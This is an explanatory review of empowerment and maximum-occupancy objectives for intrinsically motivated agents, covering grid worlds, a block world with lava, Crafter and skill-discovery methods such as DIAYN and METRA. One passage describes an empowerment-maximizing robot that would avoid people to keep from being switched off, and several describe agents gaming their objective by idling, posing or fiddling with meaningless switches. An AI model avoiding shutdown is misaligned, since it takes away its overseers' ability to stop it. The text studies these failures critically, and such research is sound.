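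The occupancy agent earns log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits per step in the middle of a room if it chooses among all nine actions with equal probability. It can earn at most 2 bits per step in a corner, where the walls leave it only four actions. It earns nothing if it always stands still, even when it could go to many places. It also earns nothing after it dies, so it has a reason to eat even though food itself carries no reward.

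The best policy under this objective picks actions at random, with the probability of each action rising exponentially with the value of the state it leads to. A well-fed agent in the open therefore moves in any direction with almost equal probability, while an agent close to starving heads for the food with little or no variation.

In the four rooms, the occupancy agent visited every cell except when the food gave very little energy. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared it with an agent that maximized survival, with a tiny bonus for reaching food. They made this second agent act at random 45 percent of the time, and at that level it survived about as long as the occupancy agent. Even so, it spent most of its time around one food source and on average did not visit the whole arena. A purely random walker starved before it got far.

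This comparison comes from advocates of the maximum occupancy principle, who proposed it and argue for it as a general theory of behavior. They judge agents by how varied their behavior is, which is very close to what their own agent maximizes, so an agent with a different objective was always likely to do worse.

The occupancy objective also has odd consequences. Suppose each of the hub's four doors leads to a sealed room where the agent has only one action left. The empowerment maximizer stays in the hub forever. The occupancy agent has to choose a door some of the time, because always choosing the same action would give it no reward. With γ = 0.99 and β = 0, its best policy is to stay with 95.6 percent probability at each step and otherwise pick a door at random. On average, it locks itself in after about 23 steps.

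Jung and colleagues describe a state with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same result. Empowerment there is 1 bit, because the agent can bring about only two outcomes. The occupancy agent can earn up to 6.64 bits per step for choosing among the 100 actions. Adding more redundant actions would make the state more attractive to an occupancy agent but leave the state's empowerment unchanged.

### A shorter horizon and hidden food

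The empowerment agent also looked only five steps ahead, while a discount factor of 0.99 gave the occupancy agent an effective horizon of about 100 steps, enough to plan a trip through all four rooms. The occupancy agent can look further because its reward adds up step by step, so an algorithm can work out the value of each state from the values of its neighbors. Empowerment doesn't add up this way, as the two-button world showed.

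Some of the contrast may therefore come from the empowerment agent's shorter horizon. But a longer horizon would not necessarily make it roam usefully. The agent might settle in a more central spot, or many cells might tie for the highest empowerment and leave it wandering among them at random, as in the corridor.

Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, objects to the experiments for different reasons. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also tested an agent based on active inference, a theory in which agents act both to reach preferred states and to reduce their uncertainty. But their agents could observe the whole state, so they had no uncertainty to reduce. Kiefer also notes that setting β to 0 removed half of the occupancy objective. He therefore puts little weight on the experimental results and concentrates on how the theories relate to each other.

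In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (September 2026), Mylonas and Moreno-Bote then repeated the comparison with hidden information. Moreno-Bote is one of the originators of the occupancy principle. The agent lives in a single 5-by-5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners. It can tell whether a source is full or empty only when it is standing there, so it keeps a running estimate of whether each one has food. In the basic version, a full source has a 20 percent chance of emptying at each step, and an empty one has the same chance of refilling. The agent can store 30 units of energy and gains 15 from a meal.

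Over 100 simulated lives, the five-step empowerment agent went to one food source and explored only the area around it. The occupancy agent visited both sources and often switched between them, making 13.3 trips per thousand steps. This agent roamed widely when it had more than about 15 units of energy and moved much more directly when it had less. The pattern was similar in a second version where a visit could use up the food.

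This rules out full observation as the sole cause of the narrow behavior, but the difference in horizons remains a possible cause. The agent in this world can't move diagonally, so the two sources are eight moves apart. An empowerment agent at one source can't reach the other within its five-step horizon, and Mylonas and Moreno-Bote attribute its local behavior to this limit. They did not try ten steps because five actions over ten steps make 9.8 million sequences, which would take too much computation.

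In the new experiment, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote ran the active inference agent at different levels of randomness. The least random version stayed at one food source almost all the time and lived longer than the occupancy agent, which roamed more. If the external standard is survival, staying near one source can be the better policy.

### Two versions of one principle?

Kiefer argues that empowerment, active inference and maximum occupancy are all forms of constrained entropy maximization, in which the agent seeks as much variety as it can get while satisfying some constraint. For empowerment, this follows from the two ways of writing the mutual information between actions A and observations S. The form H(A) − H(A | S) favors varied actions that can be identified from their results, and the form H(S) − H(S | A) favors varied observations that can be predicted from the actions. In both, the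 subtracted term is the constraint, which requires the variety to be under the agent's control.

Kiefer finds such a constraint in how the experiments model death, although the occupancy objective seems to have none. A dead agent stays in one state with one action, so it has zero entropy. When a real organism dies, its body breaks down and disorder increases, which an agent that valued every kind of entropy ought to find attractive. The agent in the experiments avoids death only because the designer has separated its actions from the rest of the world and made them end at death. This separation is explicit when β = 0, since only the agent's own actions count.

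Kiefer agrees with Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues that the occupancy formula can also approximate empowerment. If β is negative, the agent gains reward for varied actions and loses reward when their results are unpredictable. Kiefer thinks this departs from the spirit of the occupancy principle.

But the approximation doesn't reproduce the idling. In the four rooms, every action has only one result, so the second term of the reward is always zero and β has no effect. An occupancy agent with a negative β would roam the arena exactly as the original did.

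A more important difference is that the occupancy agent's reward depends on the action probabilities it actually follows. The reward of an agent that maximizes its effective empowerment would also depend on those probabilities, but it would count outcomes instead of actions. Running such an agent in the four rooms, with the same horizon as the others, would help show whether the idling comes from measuring control at all or from measuring only potential control. Neither study included one.

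## A block world rebuilt to suit the agent

The agent in the four rooms could walk and eat, but it couldn't change the rooms. Salge and colleagues wanted to know what an empowerment maximizer would do if it could rebuild its world, as beavers and bees do. In their 2014 simulations, the agent dug, built stairs and bridged a stream of lava without being given a task. The researchers count this as a success because the behavior suited the agent's body and surroundings. The results look more mixed when judged by what the agent did with its structures, or by how useful they would be to anyone else.

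### Twelve actions and room for one block

The world is a small three-dimensional grid loosely modeled on the computer game Minecraft. Each location contains earth, the agent or nothing. The agent takes one of twelve actions per turn. It can move in four directions, do nothing, destroy the block it is carrying, or reach into any of the six locations next to it. Reaching picks up a block if the agent's hands are empty and puts one down if they are full. The agent can carry only one block. It falls when nothing is beneath it, but blocks stay where they are, even in midair.

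The agent knows the rules of this world exactly. It follows the usual greedy rule and estimates 15-step empowerment from 1,000 random sequences. Only its own location counts as an outcome, so two futures with different arrangements of earth count as one if the agent ends up in the same place. Blocks therefore affect its score only by helping or hindering its movement.

*Changing the Environment based on Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge and Polani, 2013) describes an earlier version. After about 100 turns, the empowerment-maximizing agent had built something like a staircase, while an agent that acted at random had left the earth almost unchanged. The staircase therefore came from the empowerment rule and not just from the ability to move blocks.

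### Three bodies, three worlds

In the first 2014 experiment, the world was 3 by 3 locations wide and 8 high. Earth filled the lowest five levels, and the agent started in the middle of the surface. Salge and colleagues ran the same rule for 1,000 turns with three bodies.

The non-climbing agent can't step up onto a block, so if it dug down, it could never get back up. It usually stayed where it was. Its score still includes the places it could reach by digging. The nine surface locations it can walk among would be worth 3.17 bits on their own, but all 45 locations below are also within 15 steps, so its exact empowerment is log₂ 54 = 5.75 bits. (Its own estimate is lower because few random sequences dig deep.) One level down, it could reach at most 45 locations, or 5.49 bits, so the greedy rule keeps it on the surface, even though five in six of the locations that count toward its score are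 underground.

Staying on the surface is the right choice for an agent that wants to remain mobile, but the score overstates what the agent can keep doing. This would matter if the agent had to choose between places. A floor of 25 locations over solid rock scores 4.64 bits, but the agent would prefer the nine locations with earth beneath them, even though it would have less room to walk around.

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, describe the same effect at the edge of a cliff. An agent might prefer to stand where it could jump off, even if it never did. If its movements were unreliable, it would stay a little further back, because it might fall by accident.

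The flying agent can also move up and down, and it doesn't fall, so earth is only an obstacle to it. To sink one level through earth, it has to take the block below, move into the gap and get rid of the block, which takes three actions. In an empty shaft it takes one. The bottom of the world is therefore 14 actions away at the start but only five once the shaft is clear, and a random sample will almost never include the 14-action route. The agent usually cleared the central column and often left the corner blocks standing, because removing them wasn't worth leaving the middle. No action creates earth, so the destruction is permanent, which is a problem for anyone who might need the earth later, including the agent itself if its body changed.

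The climbing agent can step up one block at a time. It usually dug down first and used the earth to build a staircase to the upper levels, and the pit it left also worked as a staircase. This made its world much more accessible. In a typical run, its estimated empowerment rose until about turn 700. After that, the agent more or less stayed at the top of the stairs, idling as the agent in the four rooms did.

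### A better world for whom?

Salge and colleagues also estimated how much empowerment each of the other bodies would have had in the builder's place. The climber and the flyer each had more empowerment in the world it had built than either of the other two bodies would have had there, so neither is better than the other in every world.

The non-climber's world was an exception. The non-climber left it nearly unchanged, and the other two bodies had more empowerment there than the non-climber did, although less than in the worlds they rebuilt themselves.

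In 2013, Salge and Polani expected that an agent improving the world for itself would also improve it for others, so a group might build for its common benefit, as insects build a hive. The later results support this only for agents with similar bodies. A second climber could use the first one's stairs immediately, but the stairs are in a flyer's way, and a non-climber that fell into the pit couldn't get out. The climber's score doesn't depend on what other bodies can do. Its world happened to suit a flyer well between turns 500 and 600 of the typical run, before changing again.

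This is weaker evidence of harm than it may seem. No other agent was in the world, so nobody lost anything. Salge and colleagues placed the other bodies where the builder stood, and a flying body might have had more empowerment a few locations away. The other bodies had less empowerment than the builder, but that doesn't mean they had less than before the building started. The experiment shows that the agent ignores others' needs, which is a fault if it has to share the world. It doesn't test what happens when several agents want the same things.

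### Lava

In the second experiment, a stream of lava split the world in two, with the agent on the smaller side. An agent next to lava dies and can no longer move. In nearly all runs, the agent began by taking a block from one step away from the stream, placing it over the middle of the stream and crossing. After that, its behavior differed between runs.

The agent compared only the states one action away, so it had not planned to reach the other side, though an observer might think it had. Picking up the block raised its score because holding the block let it reach more locations within 15 steps. Putting the block over the lava then raised the score again.

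Mohamed and Rezende later found related behavior in an agent that learned from images and looked five steps ahead. In a corridor with flowing lava, the agent laid bricks to hold the lava back.

In the third experiment, lava spread through a world 8 locations long and 3 wide. It started in one corner, on top of the ground, and advanced every five turns. The agent started in another corner, walked to the middle, and dug and moved blocks as if the lava weren't there. The lava needed at least 35 turns to run the length of the world, but the agent calculated only 15 steps ahead, which covers three advances. Losing a few locations in that time hardly changed the scores, so sampling noise could easily outweigh the difference.

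From about turn 10, the scores fell as the lava cut off more of the surface. The agents then usually did one of three things:

- Most often, the agent put a block down at the level of the lava and stepped onto it. Sometimes it connected this island to other blocks. Sometimes the island remained a single block, and the agent stood on it and did nothing.
- The next most common response was to dig a hole, cover it and excavate tunnels underground. The agent's score was very low when it first dropped into the hole, then recovered as it dug.
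- Other agents stopped the lava with a dam or trench and kept part of the surface. They often relied on blocks that they had already moved, mostly by chance.

No agent died in about 50 runs, but the islands were a poor result by the agent's own standard, because the agents in tunnels ended with more empowerment. An agent that had built a dam at the start could have kept most of the surface. Under the greedy rule, it had little reason to build one until the lava was close, and by then a single block was often the best next step.

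### Survival without a penalty for dying

The program does not penalize death. The agent avoids the lava only because a dead agent has zero empowerment, as in the four rooms. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that a large negative reward for touching lava would also have kept an agent away from it. But that agent would have had no reason to dig tunnels or build bridges.

Christov-Moore and colleagues argue more generally that an agent with more empowerment can be expected to survive better, since no action has any effect after death. This holds on average, but not in every state. The agent at the edge of the cliff has higher empowerment than it would have further back, but it is also closer to a fatal fall. The perfect record in the lava worlds also depended on the agent knowing exactly how the lava would spread and which locations were deadly. An agent with a mistaken model could give a deadly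 state a high score and walk into it.

Harm that leaves the agent's options intact also doesn't lower the score. In Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World* (2017), Salge described a computer game companion that was supposed to protect the player's empowerment as well as its own. If the player had ten health points, the companion was indifferent to the loss of the first eight or nine, because the player could still do everything as before. It sometimes shot the player. The researchers fixed this by making lost health reduce what the player could do. An agent that maximized only its own empowerment would be just as indifferent to its own injuries until they removed an option within its horizon.

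Salge and Polani present self-preservation as an advantage. In their 2017 paper, they propose empowerment as a rough substitute for the third of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which requires a robot to protect its own existence. Their simulations include a robot that shuts down whenever a person comes within a fixed distance. Inside that distance the robot can't act, so its empowerment is zero. A robot that maximized only its own empowerment would therefore stay away from people to avoid being switched off, with no goal that the shutdown would interrupt. (Agents with ordinary goals may avoid shutdown because it would prevent them from achieving those goals.)

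That is a fault to anyone who needs to stop the robot. Salge and Polani propose that the robot also maximize the person's empowerment and the person's influence on what the robot senses. Their maps of these scores for simulated robots show which positions a robot would prefer, but not whether a robot that can disable its own safety system would do so.

### Picking up a block because it adds options

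The bridge-building agent picked up a block before it had any plan for it. Agents with goals acquire resources in a similar way, but this agent has no further goal. The experiment can't show whether the agent would hoard, because it can carry only one block and its score gives no credit for owning things. The flying agent destroyed the blocks it picked up.

*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a much larger world, the survival game Crafter, in which a player gathers materials, makes tools, eats, drinks and fights. Counting end points is impossible there, so the program trains a range of behaviors, called skills, and a network that predicts from the results which skill the agent used. A state gets a high score if the network can distinguish many skills used from it. A second policy then learns to move toward high-scoring states, with the long-run sum of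 their scores as its reward.

The agent collected wood and saplings, built a crafting table and made tools. It typically completed seven or eight of the game's 22 achievements per run, more than the roughly 5.5 previously reported for agents that explore without external rewards. Early in training, it built a "house" out of plants and crafting tables when enemies appeared at night. It also learned to dodge or kill zombies and skeletons, although it got no reward for staying alive. When Ji and colleagues instead rewarded an agent for every step it survived, it learned to survive but not to craft.

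The agent's resource gathering is less surprising than its survival. Ji and colleagues counted only the contents of the agent's inventory as outcomes, so the agent could raise its score only by gaining more control over what it carried. Health was not an outcome, but dying also ends the agent's control over its inventory. The experiment doesn't show that the agent hoarded resources, because Ji and colleagues did not measure whether it collected more than it used.

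They describe the agent as accumulating empowerment and then spending it, but the policy that maximizes empowerment only accumulates it. Nothing in that policy's objective rewards using the options it gains, so the designers had the program hand control after 100 steps to a randomly chosen skill, which uses the materials for the remaining 900. Their robot simulations are divided in the same way. In one, a simulated ant walked to the center of an arena and stayed there. In another, a gripper moved behind some blocks and stayed there until a skill took over and knocked them about.

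### Counting only options the agent can take back

The non-climber's underground locations have an obvious remedy, which is not to count places from which the agent can't return. Kim and Polani, in *Exploring Empowerment as a Basis for Quantifying Sustainability*, had proposed this in 2009, and Salge and colleagues mention it in their discussion of the non-climber. In a deterministic world, the measure is

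sustainable Eₙ(s) = log₂ (number of states the agent can reach from s within n steps and return from within n steps)

Kim and Polani give the example of a robot that can travel a distance d on one battery charge. Ordinary empowerment counts every position within d of the charging station. But a robot that goes further than d/2 can't get back, so sustainable empowerment counts only positions within d/2. On an open floor, halving the distance leaves about a quarter of the positions, which lowers the score by about 2 bits.

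A test of sustainable empowerment used a landscape with a high ridge, where the agent could always step down but could climb only gentle slopes. Ordinary empowerment was highest on the low plain and on the ridge, where the agent could descend on either side. Sustainable empowerment on the ridge was more than 2 bits below the maximum, because the agent couldn't climb back up from most of the places it could descend to. An agent that maximized sustainable empowerment would therefore prefer the plain. In the block world, the same correction would lower the non-climber's score on the surface from 5.75 bits to 3.17, which matches the nine locations it can keep using.

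Kim and Polani scored positions but did not run an agent. A greedy agent that used their measure would still make irreversible mistakes, because sustainable empowerment measures whether the agent can return to a state once it is there, but not whether the move into that state was reversible. In the hub with four doors to sealed rooms, the agent can return only to the hub, so the hub's score is log₂ 1 = 0. Each sealed room also scores zero. Staying in the hub therefore ties with entering any of the four rooms, and an agent that breaks ties at random has an 80 percent chance of locking itself in on its first move, whereas ordinary empowerment kept it in the hub.

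Something similar happens on a one-block island in the lava. If the agent isn't holding a block, it dies at every other location it can reach. Ordinary empowerment counts these deaths as different outcomes because they happen in different places, and this is the only reason the island scores above zero. Sustainable empowerment leaves them out, so the island scores zero, the same as death, and the agent would have no reason to stay on it.

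The measure also depends on what has to be restored. Kim and Polani required the whole world to return to its earlier state, and they noted that this condition becomes weaker when the agent's sensors miss part of the world. The block-world agent senses only its own location, so only its location has to be restored. A non-climber with this sensor that dropped one level could tunnel to all nine locations there and back to where it landed, which is again worth 3.17 bits. Its exact score would be the same on both levels, so it would have no reason to avoid dropping down for good. A flyer would keep destroying blocks because each destroyed block gives it more places to go and return from, and the loss of the block no longer counts once it has happened.

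Sustainable empowerment also does not distinguish a return trip of one step from one that takes all n. Kim and Polani suggest measuring the average length of the return trip separately. They had no established way to choose n for sustainable empowerment. The measure also does not prevent idling, since in a world that never changes, the agent can find the position with the highest sustainable empowerment and stay there.

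## A notebook, a switch and a robot's pose: control over things that do not matter

The stairs and tunnels in the block world let the agent reach more places, but empowerment gives equal credit for control over things that do not matter, such as marks on a page. Belikov describes several thought experiments in which such control earns the agent a very high score. No agent was run in them, but the scores are easy to check by hand. Researchers have observed a related failure in simulated robots, which learned to strike poses instead of walking.

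### Random symbols, idle switches and empty messages

Suppose an agent has a notebook. At each of k steps it writes one of K symbols, and at the end its sensor shows the page. Every sequence of symbols leaves a different page, so there are Kᵏ possible pages, and the agent's empowerment is

log₂ Kᵏ = k · log₂ K

This is the highest score that K actions allow. With 26 letters and five steps, it is 23.5 bits, compared with 5.93 bits for an agent that spends the five steps walking on an open grid.

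An agent rewarded for the control it exercises gets the full 23.5 bits only if it writes every letter with equal probability, regardless of the letters before it. It would earn less by writing English, because some letters are more common than others and each one limits what can follow. An agent that wrote the same useful note every time would earn nothing.

In another version of the example, a dealer turns over one card per step and leaves it on the table, while a robot waves left for red and right for black. The final stack shows how the robot waved, so the mutual information between k waves and the final table is k bits, even though the cards caused the waves. Under the original definition of empowerment, this doesn't count as control, because the agent has to choose its actions in advance, and the table would then hold no information about the waves. An estimate learned from the robot's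 ordinary behavior can still count it. Belikov shows that the reward for copying disappears if the program counts only the randomness left in each action once the robot has seen the card. This doesn't help with the notebook, because the randomness there is the agent's own.

A switch with many settings attracts the agent in the same way. If the agent can turn a switch to any of 100 settings in one step, it has 6.64 bits of control, even if the switch isn't connected to anything, while a button that opens or closes a food store gives it only 1 bit. Belikov compares the agent at the switch to a person hooked on a computer game, which also responds immediately and predictably.

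Two agents can also give each other something to control. In Belikov's example, agent A sends a letter picked at random from an alphabet, and agent B replies predictably, perhaps by repeating it. With 26 letters, the reply has an entropy of 4.70 bits before A picks its letter and none afterwards, so A gains 4.70 bits. They then swap roles, and B gains the same. Both get the maximum for an alphabet of that size, although neither has told the other anything useful. The arrangement needs cooperation, because an agent gains nothing by repeating the other's letter. Belikov expects that agents might stop replying if replying used energy.

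These scores all arise because mutual information depends only on how probable the outcomes are and how reliably they reveal the agent's actions, not on what the outcomes are. If the 100 settings controlled the water supply of 100 towns, the switch would still score 6.64 bits. Two outcomes count as fully different if the sensor can tell them apart, whether they differ by one letter on a page or by a town's drinking water. Shannon deliberately left meaning out of his theory because a telephone line has to carry any message, but an agent whose only goal is to maximize his measure has no way to tell which outcomes matter.

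Adding another information measure doesn't necessarily make an agent seek control over things that matter. Belikov imagines an agent that can repaint a 16-by-16 grid of black and white pixels. If it has time to set every pixel, it has 256 bits of empowerment, and nearly all the images it can make look like television static. He suggests an extra reward for images in which one patch helps to predict another. This reward is zero for both blank and random images, but he acknowledges that barcodes and repeated textures could score highly.

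### Bigger actions and smaller noise

The notebook's score is at least finite. If actions can take any value on a continuous scale, there may be no upper limit. Suppose the agent pushes an object with force A, and the sensor reads A plus some random noise. If both follow a bell curve, with standard deviation σ for the action and N for the noise, the mutual information is

I = ½ · log₂(1 + σ²/N²)

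Empowerment is 0.5 bits when the actions are as large as the noise, 3.33 bits when they are ten times as large, 6.64 at 100 times, and 9.97 at 1,000 times. An agent can therefore keep raising its score by taking larger actions, and the score rises just as much if the noise shrinks by the same factor.

Belikov recommends limiting the range or spread of the actions. Mohamed and Rezende met the same problem in 2015 and limited the entropy of the actions. A limit on range alone isn't enough, because each halving of a small noise level still adds about 1 bit of empowerment. In a world without noise, the agent could encode an unlimited amount of information in the later decimal places of a single push. To prevent this, Belikov suggests adding noise to the observations or the actions.

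The amount of noise determines which differences count. Noise of about a meter in a robot's position would hide a shuffle of the feet but not a walk across the room. A designer who picks the noise level is therefore judging which differences matter, even if the choice looks technical.

### Robots that strike poses

Skill discovery is a way of teaching a robot a set of behaviors before anyone gives it a task. Two of the best-known methods are VIC (Gregor et al., 2016) and DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need", Eysenbach et al., 2018). The survey *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) classes both as empowerment maximization.

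The program draws a skill at random, for example a number from 1 to 50, and the robot keeps it for a whole episode. The robot receives this number as an extra input, so it can learn to behave differently for each one. A second network, the discriminator, predicts the number from the robot's behavior, and the robot gets more reward when the prediction is better. VIC bases the prediction on the last state of the episode, while DIAYN uses individual states along the way and adds a bonus for random actions. If a skill counts as one long action, the average score of the predictions is a lower bound on how much information the robot's actions carry into later states, and therefore a lower bound on its empowerment.

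With 50 equally likely skills, the mutual information is at most log₂ 50 = 5.64 bits. A robot can reach this maximum by running to 50 different places, or by standing still and holding its legs at 50 slightly different angles. Poses are easier to learn, and they vary less from one attempt to the next, so the discriminator can tell them apart more easily. In Belikov's example, an agent at the center of a circle can divide it into slices, one per skill, and step just far enough into each slice for the discriminator to recognize the skill.

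Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, tested this on simulated robots, repeating each experiment eight times. When trained with DIAYN, a four-legged robot called Ant learned to take up various postures while staying in place. Ant and HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, also changed state less between the start and end of an episode when trained with DIAYN than when acting at random. The same was true with DADS, a related method that predicts the next state from the skill.

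When HalfCheetah had to jump over hurdles using skills it had already learned, the DIAYN and DADS skills did worse after two million training episodes than after 500,000. Park and colleagues attribute this to the objective, which rewards predictable behavior.

They say the problem arises because mutual information doesn't change when every state is rescaled. If all the robot's movements shrank to a thousandth of their size and the sensor could still distinguish them, the score would stay the same. The objective therefore has infinitely many best solutions, some of which involve running, and training tends to find the easiest one.

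The agent in the four rooms idled because it got credit for places it never visited. That explanation doesn't apply to these robots, which earn reward only for differences they actually produce. Rewarding a robot only for control it exercises can still leave it standing in one place.

### Limiting what the sensor reports

One remedy is to remove the unimportant things from the agent's observations. If the notebook and the switch don't appear there, they add nothing to its score. The block-world and Crafter agents were designed with this kind of restriction on what counts.

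For walking robots, researchers usually give the discriminator only the robot's horizontal position. It then can't distinguish different leg angles in the same spot, so the robot has to move. Park and colleagues point out that someone has to specify in advance which measurements matter, and that the robot then neglects skills that don't change its position, such as turning on the spot.

The sensor restriction also doesn't guarantee that the robot goes far. Once the discriminator can tell the end points apart, traveling farther adds no reward. In a simple world where the state was only a moving point's position, a version of DIAYN trained on ten-step episodes reached every goal when goals lay within 10 units of the start in each direction. It reached 35 percent when they could be up to 40 units away and 15 percent at 80, even though it had 100 steps to get there. Part of this drop may come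 from how DIAYN picks a skill for an unfamiliar goal, so the result isn't a clean test of the sensor restriction.

Leaving something out of the sensor also means that the agent's objective doesn't account for what happens to it. DUSDi, a method from 2024, rewards mutual information between skills and chosen variables and penalizes mutual information between skills and the other variables. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) reports that this doesn't always prevent side effects. If a robot knocks over and breaks the same vase whichever skill it uses, the broken vase provides no information about the skill, so the mutual information is zero and there is no penalty.

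A designer who knows which variables matter can therefore exclude a particular toy from what the sensor measures. But this may also exclude something the agent needs later, such as a switch that looks useless now but may eventually open a door.

### Rewarding distance

Another remedy is to reward the robot for how different its outcomes are, and not just for whether an observer can tell them apart. The method that Park and colleagues proposed in 2022, called LSD, trains a network φ that places every state on a map. Each skill z is a direction on this map, and at each step the robot earns

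reward = (φ(next state) − φ(current state)) · z

The agent gets more reward the further it moves across the map in the direction of its skill. Distances on the map can't be larger than the actual differences between states, so the network can't make a tiny movement look like a long one.

LSD's objective comes from splitting a version of VIC's objective into two terms. Suppose a skill has length 1 and the robot travels a distance x on the map in exactly the skill's direction. The VIC score is then x − x²/2, apart from a constant, which peaks at x = 1 and falls beyond that. Since VIC doesn't fix the scale of the map, a small change of pose can count as a distance of 1. LSD drops the second term and fixes the scale, so going further always raises the score.

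With LSD, Ant learned to travel far from its starting point in almost every direction. It went farther than with DIAYN and DADS, even when those methods used only position. When set to learn 16 separate skills, it found five ways of moving, six of rotating, three poses and two flips.

LSD needs a sensible way to measure the difference between two states. Comparing pixel values often doesn't work for camera images, since a shadow can change more pixels than a step forward. In *METRA*, Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) instead used temporal distance, the smallest number of steps it takes to get from one state to another. They compared METRA with 11 earlier methods across five simulated tasks, generally with eight runs each. Only METRA learned to move both a four-legged robot and a humanoid in various directions from 64-by-64-pixel images.

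Park and colleagues scored coverage partly by counting the locations the robots visited, which favors a method that seeks distance, as METRA does. But METRA's skills also did best or nearly best on most of five later tasks, so its advantage didn't come only from the scoring. The skills still relied on a choice about the sensor, because in the image-based walking tests Park and colleagues colored the floor so that a robot could tell where it was.

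Temporal distance deals with Belikov's switch but not with his notebook. It measures how long a change takes, and useless changes can take a long time. If the agent can turn the switch from any setting to any other in one step, all 100 settings lie within one step of each other. However long it keeps turning the switch, it can move at most one unit across METRA's map. A 50-step walk in a straight line can move it 50 units. But filling 50 blank spaces in a notebook also takes 50 steps, so that can move it 50 units too. The same is true of a dial that turns only one click at a time.

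METRA also treats distance as the same in both directions, using the shorter of the two when they differ. A sealed room that the agent can enter in one step but never leave therefore counts as one step away. Because the rewards add up to the map distance between the first and last states, a movement that ends where it began earns nothing overall. If the sensor reported only joint angles, a complete stride would end where it began, so the robot would gain nothing by taking more strides.

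### Is mutual information really to blame?

Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?* (MISL stands for mutual information skill learning), dispute the explanation that METRA works because it abandons mutual information. They showed mathematically that the objective METRA uses to train its map is approximately a lower bound on mutual information. They also found that METRA enforces its limit of one unit per step only on average. After long training on Ant, the average squared distance was 0.9884, close to the limit of 1, but individual steps varied widely and some exceeded it.

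They then built a simpler method, contrastive successor features (CSF), which trains the map directly on the mutual information bound. Over ten runs on each of six tasks, CSF explored about as well as METRA overall, though it did much better with a robot arm and worse with a four-legged robot controlled from images. This is good evidence that METRA's success doesn't depend on the distance theory behind it.

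CSF uses a bound on mutual information that has two terms. One rewards movement in the direction of the skill, and the other subtracts more as the movement gets larger. CSF trains the map with both terms but, like METRA, trains the robot with only the first, so the robot's reward isn't mutual information. When Zheng and colleagues added the second term to the robot's reward, so that the robot maximized the full bound, it failed to discover skills on Ant. Their paper supports using mutual information to learn the map, but this test counts against using it as the robot's goal.

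LSD, METRA and CSF all use the reward formula given above. They differ in how they train the map and keep it from stretching small movements. CSF's performance collapsed when Zheng and colleagues tried other formulas for matching movements to skills. Neither CSF nor METRA worked reliably in a game with five rooms, where the layout changed and the agent could see only part of it. That game is closer to the worlds in which an agent might need a broad set of options.

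Later papers still describe the original problem. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* (2025) notes that methods based on mutual information usually prefer static skills, and *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (2026) cites reports of redundant skills and skills confined to a small area. It also says that newer methods based on distance or on InfoNCE, the estimator that picks the true outcome from a batch, transfer better to later tasks. Better representations therefore seem to fix much of the problem of static skills.

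*The Geometry of Empowerment* suggests that an agent could maximize a form of empowerment, which is a measure of information, and still take distance into account. It considers an agent that starts a new skill whenever the last one ends, and a form of empowerment that measures how much the first skill affects the states that follow. The maximum of this quantity equals the largest expected reduction in temporal distance to future states that the agent can get by committing to a first skill. But this distance is measured in time, so it has the same difficulty with a slow, useless task.

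Other researchers give the agent outside information about what matters. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) describes one method that uses language to make skills differ in meaning and another that uses knowledge of which changes people want. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) starts from examples of motion. These methods may produce more useful robots, but they abandon the idea that the agent needs no information about what people value.

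### An energy budget

Belikov doubts that any change to the agent can solve the problem, which he thinks affects all rewards based on information. People who love computer games eventually stop to eat, so he proposes changing the world instead. Every action would use energy, and an agent running low would become weaker and clumsier until it found food. Food would carry no reward of its own. (He also suggests that other agents might disturb a toy and make it harder to control.)

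His suggested formulas multiply each action by the energy level e, which runs from 0 to 1, and add noise of size −ln e. If actions have a standard deviation of 1 and we ignore his limits on weakness and noise, the agent has 3.10 bits of control at 90 percent energy and only 0.30 at 50 percent, so it would have a strong reason to eat long before it starved. At full energy the formulas add no noise and the score is infinite, so they need the extra noise he recommends for continuous actions.

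An agent that needs to eat may still spend most of its time at the switch. Suppose a full charge lasts 100 steps, actions stay reliable until it is nearly gone, and food is five steps from the switch. The agent can spend 90 steps turning the switch, at 6.64 bits each, and 10 walking to the food and back, at 2 bits each. It averages 6.18 bits per step, compared with 2 for an agent that only walks. The energy-limited agent in the four rooms behaved similarly, shuttling between food and one favorite spot.

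The budget would work better if food were scarce, far from the toy or hard to catch. It could also make things worse, because if running uses more energy than moving a leg slightly, a robot has one more reason to strike poses. Writing random letters in a notebook might take less energy than any other way of gaining control.

Belikov has not yet reported results. He plans a world of predators and prey that includes a controllable toy, a source of noise and a channel for messages between predators. He would measure the time agents spend on toys, how much of the space they cover and how low their energy falls before they start to hunt. One comparison would switch off the effect of energy on actions. Another would replace the prey with stationary food, because prey that reacts to a predator is also something to control, and an agent might chase it without needing to eat.

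## An agent that avoids unpredictable neighbors

The notebook and the switch keep an agent busy because they respond reliably, but other agents often don't. When a neighbor moves at random, the agent's own actions no longer fully determine where it ends up, so its empowerment falls. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) describes a simulated agent whose only goal was empowerment. It steered around a neighbor that moved at random but ran into one whose path it could predict.

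### What noise costs

Noise is variation in outcomes that the agent's actions do not determine. The empowerment formula subtracts H(S | A), the uncertainty that remains about the outcome once the action is known, and noise makes this term greater than zero.

Suppose an agent can choose between two places. In the first, it has two actions, and each always has its own result, so its empowerment is 1 bit. In the second, it has four actions and four possible results, but half the time chance replaces the result with one of the four picked at random. The random pick is the intended result one time in four. Each action therefore has its intended result with probability 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625, and each of the other three results with probability 0.125. The score is highest when the agent uses all four actions equally often:

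H(S) = log₂ 4 = 2 bits

H(S | A) = −0.625 log₂ 0.625 − 3 × 0.125 log₂ 0.125 = 1.55 bits

empowerment = 2 − 1.55 = 0.45 bits

An empowerment maximizer therefore prefers the place with two actions. The four actions would give the agent more than 1 bit of empowerment only if chance interfered less than about 25 percent of the time. If chance interfered half the time, the agent would need 12 actions to have more empowerment than it gets from two reliable ones.

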